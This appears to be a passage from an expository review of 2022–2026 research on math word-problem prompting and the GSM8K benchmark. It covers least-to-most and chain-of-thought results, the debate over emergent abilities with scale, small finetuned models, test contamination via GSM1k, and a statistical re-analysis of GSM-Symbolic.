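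| Solution | Anna has 2 + 5 = 7 apples. Together they have 5 + 7 = 12. The answer is 12. | 1. Anna has 2 + 5 = 7 apples. 2. Together they have 5 + 7 = 12. The answer is 12. |

The list of subproblems raised the solve rate of code-davinci-002 from 60.87% to 62.39%, a gain within sampling error. On problems that take five or more steps, the rate rose from 39.07% to 45.23%. The published percentages fit a count of 325 such problems, of which the model solved 127 with the chain-of-thought prompt and 147 with the least-to-most prompt. This difference of 20 problems accounts for the entire overall gain, because the two prompts did equally well on shorter problems. The pattern fits the method's purpose, but the evidence is thin. If the two scores were independent, the 6.2-point gain on the longer problems would have a standard error of 3.9 points. The gain would be significant only if both prompts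 tended to fail on the same problems.

Least-to-most prompting lost its advantage over chain-of-thought prompting when the exemplars were better. The team took problems from GSM8K's training set and wrote a separate prompt for each stage, with seven exemplars for splitting a problem and four for solving the parts. Least-to-most prompting scored 68.01%, while chain-of-thought prompting with the same four problems scored 68.61%. Most of the test problems took no more steps than these exemplars, so there was less need for a method that handles harder problems than the exemplars.

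The gap between chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting was much larger on SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands into sequences of actions. For example, "look thrice after jump" becomes one jump followed by three looks. In the hardest version, the test sequences are longer than the training sequences. Both prompts contained the same 14 examples of translating commands, and the least-to-most method had another eight that showed how to break up a long command. code-davinci-002 reached 16.2% accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting and 99.7% with least-to-most prompting.

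GSM8K was a poor test of what least-to-most prompting could do. Its word problems lack the markers, such as "after" and "thrice", that make SCAN commands easy to split, and working out what to calculate first is much of the difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found that when a person supplied the right subproblems, the model could solve nearly every GSM8K problem it had missed. An ordinary chain of thought also already works through a word problem piece by piece, so an explicit list of subproblems adds less.

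### Mistakes in the exemplars

The 68.61% for chain-of-thought prompting was originally 62.77%. According to a footnote in the paper by Zhou and colleagues, one of the four exemplars in an earlier version contained a mistake. In that exemplar, Sandy buys drinks for $17 with a twenty-dollar bill, and the problem is to find her change. The solution stopped at 17 instead of subtracting it from 20 to get 3.

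Correcting that exemplar raised the score by 5.8 points, about three standard errors. Compared with the uncorrected score, least-to-most prompting would have seemed five points better. The mistake may have lowered the score so much because it showed the model a solution that ends one step too early. With standard prompting, where the exemplar gave only the wrong answer, correcting it lowered the score from 18.65% to 17.06%, which is within sampling error.

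Wang and colleagues had tested LaMDA with a different kind of mistake, replacing the numbers in the exemplars' steps with random ones but keeping the final answers, which produced lines such as "7 + 6 = 5". With greedy decoding, the solve rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Voting over 40 samples raised it to 23.4%, which more than made up for the drop but was still below the 27.7% for correct exemplars with voting.

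### The gains side by side

The four papers measured their gains against different baselines. Chain-of-thought and zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting started from models that wrote no steps, whereas self-consistency and least-to-most prompting started from models that already did. All of these GSM8K scores are from 2022:

| Paper | Model | Baseline | New method | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
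| Wei and colleagues | PaLM 540B | Standard prompting, 17.9% | Chain of thought, 56.9% | 39.0 |
| Wei and colleagues | code-davinci-002 | Standard prompting, 19.7% | Chain of thought, 63.1% | 43.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | PaLM 540B | Greedy chain of thought, 56.5% | Vote among 40, 74.4% | 17.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | code-davinci-002 | Greedy chain of thought, 60.1% | Vote among 40, 78.0% | 17.9 |
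| Kojima and colleagues | text-davinci-002 | Question only, 10.4% | Added phrase, 40.7% | 30.3 |
| Kojima and colleagues | PaLM 540B | Question only, 12.5% | Added phrase, 43.0% | 30.5 |
| Zhou and colleagues | code-davinci-002 | Chain of thought, one exemplar, 60.87% | Least-to-most, one exemplar, 62.39% | 1.5 |
| Zhou and colleagues | code-davinci-002 | Chain of thought, engineered, 68.61% | Least-to-most, engineered, 68.01% | −0.6 |

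Three of the papers report different scores for the same eight-exemplar prompt on code-davinci-002: 63.1% from Wei and colleagues, 60.1% from Wang and colleagues, and 61.2% from Zhou and colleagues. This three-point spread is twice the overall gain from least-to-most prompting. The test problems were the same, so the choice of problems cannot explain it. More likely causes are small differences in how the teams extracted the final number, or changes OpenAI made to the model between the experiments. LaMDA's score with this prompt also varied, from 14.3% in the final version of the January paper to 17.1% in the March paper. Small gaps between scores from separate papers are therefore even less reliable than sampling error alone would suggest.

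## Does reasoning emerge with scale? The claim and its tests since June 2022

The largest gains of 2022 came from models with more than 100 billion parameters. In much smaller models, chain-of-thought prompting had no effect or lowered the score. In their January paper, Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting is an emergent ability that improves results only at around 100 billion parameters. In June, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) included this finding in a general claim about emergent abilities in language models.

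### The claim and the scores behind it

Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that no one could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. On a graph, performance stays near chance up to a certain model size and then rises well above chance. They also apply the term to prompting methods that bring no gain until a model is large enough. Their list includes all four methods of 2022, with chain-of-thought prompting for math problems and self-consistency emerging at 68B parameters, and the zero-shot and least-to-most methods at 175B.

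These are the GSM8K solve rates by model size from the chain-of-thought paper, all from 2022:

| Model | Standard prompting | Chain of thought | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 8B | 3.2% | 1.6% | −1.6 |
| LaMDA 68B | 5.7% | 8.2% | +2.5 |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5% | 14.3% | +7.8 |
| GPT 6.7B | 4.0% | 2.4% | −1.6 |
| GPT 175B | 15.6% | 46.9% | +31.3 |
| PaLM 8B | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6% | 29.9% | +20.3 |
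| PaLM 540B | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 |

The even smaller LaMDA and GPT models also did worse with chains of thought. Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical steps, and often repeated themselves or never gave an answer that a program could read. Part of the drop may come from the format, since a model that answers directly at least gives a number.

PaLM's results do not fit a threshold near 100B. The 62B model tripled its score with chains of thought and gained more than twice as many points as LaMDA 137B. LaMDA 68B, slightly larger than PaLM 62B, gained only 2.5 points. The team tested no PaLM model between 8B and 62B, so PaLM's gains could have started anywhere in that range.

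Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, fits the results somewhat better than model size. Wei, Tay and colleagues list similar compute for PaLM 62B (2.9 × 10²³ operations) and GPT-3 175B (3.1 × 10²³), and both models gained a lot despite their different sizes. LaMDA 68B had less than half as much, 1.3 × 10²³. But LaMDA 137B probably had about twice the compute of LaMDA 68B, if both trained on the same amount of text, and it gained only 7.8 points, so compute can't be the whole explanation either. Wei, Tay and colleagues wrote that better training data might lower the threshold, and they did not claim that any particular size was necessary.

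Kojima and colleagues found similar curves using "Let's think step by step" in place of exemplars. Without a chain of thought, scores on GSM8K and MultiArith rose slowly or not at all with model size, but with one they rose steeply in the larger GPT-3 and PaLM models. The pattern therefore does not depend on exemplars, though the result is weaker as a replication because it came mostly from the same model families.

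To see what changes with size, Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong answers from PaLM 62B. The model had misunderstood the problem in 20 of them, left out one step in 18, and made other errors, such as repetition or invented facts, in 7. PaLM 540B corrected a substantial share of each kind. In one problem, Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. The 62B model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the 540B model first converted 4 feet to 48 inches and got 8.

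The sample contained only problems that the smaller model had not solved, so the larger model could only look better in this comparison. PaLM 540B was better at several things, and Wei and colleagues thought that a variety of abilities was involved, so the comparison also doesn't suggest that a single skill emerged between the two sizes.

### Does all-or-nothing scoring create the jump?

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many sudden jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that a task requires L tokens in a row to be right, that each is right with probability p, and that errors are independent. Then

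accuracy ≈ p^L

The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a word problem. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each right with probability 0.5, it solves 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of such problems. With a probability of 0.7 it solves 17%, and with 0.9 it solves 59%. The first increase of 0.2 adds 14 points and the second adds 42. Someone who saw only the final scores might think the model had suddenly learned to reason.

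Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of measure, using GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When they counted how many tokens were wrong instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test problems, even the small models scored above chance on the strict measure. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, both all-or-nothing. The team also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing a strict enough measure. They did not test GSM8K, and they wrote that their results do not rule out real emergent abilities.

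GSM8K scoring is all-or-nothing too, so the argument should apply. If every problem took five steps, PaLM's chain-of-thought scores of 4.1%, 29.9% and 56.9% would correspond to step accuracies of about 53%, 79% and 89%, which looks much more like steady improvement. These figures are only illustrative, because GSM8K problems take two to eight steps and errors are not independent.

PaLM 540B scored 39 points higher on GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting than with standard prompting. The model, problems and scoring were the same in both cases, so the scoring cannot have caused the gap.

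Compounding errors may explain why chain-of-thought prompting beats standard prompting only above a certain model size. With standard prompting, the model gives the answer directly, while with a chain of thought it has to get every step right. If each step is right 53% of the time, a five-step chain succeeds about 4% of the time, slightly less often than PaLM 8B's direct answers. At 79%, it succeeds about 30% of the time, three times as often as PaLM 62B's direct answers. Steady improvement in individual steps, without any new ability, is therefore enough to make chain-of-thought prompting useless in a small model and very useful in a large one.

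### Replies to the objection

Wei, Tay and colleagues had anticipated part of this in 2022. They acknowledged that scoring only the final answer could hide gradual progress, but called this an incomplete explanation, because sudden improvement also occurs on multiple-choice tasks, where the answer is a single choice. But multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA seemed to improve suddenly and found that the jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

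Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied more directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of 1.5B, 6B and 32B parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text and tested them at regular intervals. They looked at training loss instead of size. Training loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2.2), or about 11%.

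On GSM8K with few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, all three models stayed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. Models with the same loss had about the same score, whatever their size. By this account, a small model can acquire the ability if it trains for long enough. Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss.

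They also checked whether the threshold survives a change of scoring, but only on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. The probability that the models gave to the right option stayed flat until the loss fell to the same value, about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but until that point it was no better than 0.75, the score for giving each of the four options a probability of 25% (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²). This is good evidence that the threshold on those exams is not an effect of the scoring. For GSM8K they used only the strict score, so the flat stretch there could still be one.

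Other evidence of sudden change comes from much simpler tasks. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that when small models learned addition from different random starting points, their results fell into separate clusters instead of spreading out evenly. This happened even on a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, concludes that the choice of measure explains only some reported cases of emergence, since some sharp changes also appear in continuous measures and inside the models during training.

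The 2022 GSM8K scores show that larger models in the same family gained more from writing out steps. The evidence doesn't establish a sudden jump, because each family has only one or two sizes above 8B and the way GSM8K is scored makes late progress look larger than it is.

### Small models that solve GSM8K

*TinyGSM* (Liu, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) reached 81.5% with two models of 1.3B parameters each, which is evidence against the claim that the ability requires around 100B parameters. The team had GPT-3.5 write 12.3 million variations on GSM8K's training problems, with solutions as short Python programs, for about $3,600. Finetuning a 1.3B model on these raised its score from 44.6% to 68.2%. A second 1.3B model, a verifier, then picked the best of 48 attempts. In 2021, OpenAI had extrapolated that finetuning would need a model with 10¹⁶ parameters to score 80%.

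Without a verifier, a 125M-parameter model scored 63.1%, and a model about ten times larger scored only 5.1 points higher. The 125M model also scored higher than PaLM 540B had with chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, despite having less than a four-thousandth of the parameters.

The comparison makes the small models look more capable than they were, because a Python interpreter did their arithmetic and their training problems closely resembled the test. They also owed much of their skill to a larger model, GPT-3.5, which wrote the training problems and solutions. Liu and colleagues measured GPT-3.5's own score at 77.4%, which the small models beat only with the help of the verifier. Their result shows that the right training data can make up for size on one narrow kind of problem, but it provides little evidence about whether such a small model could reason about anything else.

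The same result has since appeared in general-purpose models, without special training data for one test. Llama 3.1 8B, which Mehrafarin and colleagues tested in 2026, solved 84.6% of GSM8K with written steps and 8.7% without. In 2022, PaLM 8B scored 4.1% with written steps and 4.9% without. The two models are about the same size, so the difference must come from training data and methods. An 8B model can now gain more from a chain of thought than any of the large models did in 2022.

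Model size can matter little when training data is scarce. Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning*, compared models trained only on 385,000 GSM8K-style examples, with no earlier training on general text. With ordinary training on worked solutions, a 0.5B-parameter model scored 20.3% and a 3B model 22.7%, a difference within sampling error.

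Kong and colleagues' 0.2B model scored 25.9% on GSM8K in a single attempt and 31.5% after 30 rounds of revision. In each round, the model writes a solution, adjusts an internal summary of its approach to fit that solution better, and writes a new solution. The final score is close to the 33% to 35% that OpenAI's finetuned 175B model scored in 2021, though the smaller model was trained on about 50 times as many worked problems.

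### Are the models remembering the test?

GSM8K has been public since 2021, so its test problems may have ended up in training data. To find out how much this inflates scores, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Scale AI had people write the problems without help from language models and kept the set private at first.

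The comparison depends on the GSM1k problems being no harder than those in GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues matched the two sets on the number of steps and the size of the answers. They also asked people to pick out the one GSM1k problem from a group with four GSM8K problems, and people succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set may be slightly easier.

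The worst-affected models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K. For a model that solves about 70% of the problems, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a drop of that size is not chance. Nearly all models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k, while the leading models of 2024, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorized those problems. The correlation was moderate (r² = 0.36), so memorization is probably not the only cause.

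Even the models whose scores dropped the most on GSM1k could solve many of its problems, which they had never seen. Phi-2, with 2.7B parameters, did 6% worse than on GSM8K but still solved over half of them. Memorized answers therefore cannot account for most of the scores. But the new problems closely imitate GSM8K, so the test is less useful for telling whether models have learned general reasoning or the usual patterns of such problems.

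### Changing the names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues, addressed this second possibility. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each with 50 sets of new names and numbers, producing 5,000 variants. A model that understands a problem should solve the variants as easily as the original. All 25 models tested tended to do worse on the variants, and the researchers took this as a sign that language models do not reason logically.

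Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main experiment with 20 of the models and found the evidence much weaker. The 5,000 variants are not 5,000 independent problems, because the 50 versions of one problem tend to be easy or hard together. They used a statistical model that takes this into account:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a + b × V + u

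Here p is the probability of a right answer, V is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant, u is the difficulty of the template, and b is the effect of changing the names and numbers. To see how uncertain b was, they estimated it again 2,000 times for each model, each time with a new random set of templates drawn from the 100.

The change was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models. Długosz and colleagues found that the variants used significantly larger numbers, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had written. After they corrected for this, four of the eight effects were no longer significant. Changing the wording or format of the worked exemplars removed the effect for five of the eight models under all four alternative prompts. Having the models write Python code removed the effect of large numbers, which suggests that some of the errors were in arithmetic, not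 reasoning.

The failures looked mainly like reliance on learned patterns in only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B. Others had trouble with large numbers or with keeping track of what each number referred to, and Llama 3 8B often gave no answer when the format changed.

The re-evaluation undermines the sweeping conclusion that language models in general cannot reason. The eight significant results are unlikely to be just luck, since 20 tests at the 5% level would produce about one false positive on average. The other 12 models may also have been affected, because a test with only 100 templates can easily miss a real drop of a few points. All 20 models had fewer than 30B parameters and were at least two years old, so neither side's results reveal much about the strongest models of 2026. Długosz and colleagues also left out Mirzadeh and colleagues' harder variants and those with irrelevant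 information, so their criticism does not cover those results.

### What GSM8K is still good for

GSM8K can no longer separate the best models. Liu and colleagues measured 97% for GPT-4 in 2023, with answers written in Python, and by June 2024 the top models' reported scores were above 95%, according to Zhang and colleagues. At 97%, a model gets about 40 of the 1,319 problems wrong. The standard error at that score is about half a point, so a one-point lead could easily be luck.

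Some of the errors that models still make on GSM8K are probably due to faults in the test. OpenAI's checks in 2021 suggested that about 22 test problems might have wrong or ambiguous answers, which could account for over half the errors of a model that scores 97%. Zhang and colleagues also noticed a few stored answers that are not positive whole numbers, probably by mistake. GSM8K-Platinum, a 2025 revision of the test set, is meant to fix such errors.

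Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95% on it. They expected grade-school math to be too easy by then to help much in comparing new models.

Researchers still use GSM8K in 2026 for cheaper experiments. The problems are short, a program can score them, and small models still fail enough of them to leave room for improvement. This let Kong and colleagues use it to compare training methods on models of 3B parameters or fewer. GSM8K also suits research on what happens inside a model, such as the experiments in which He and colleagues triggered step-by-step reasoning without asking for it. Those experiments need problems that a model can solve with written steps but usually not without them, and GSM8K still provides such problems for many small open models.
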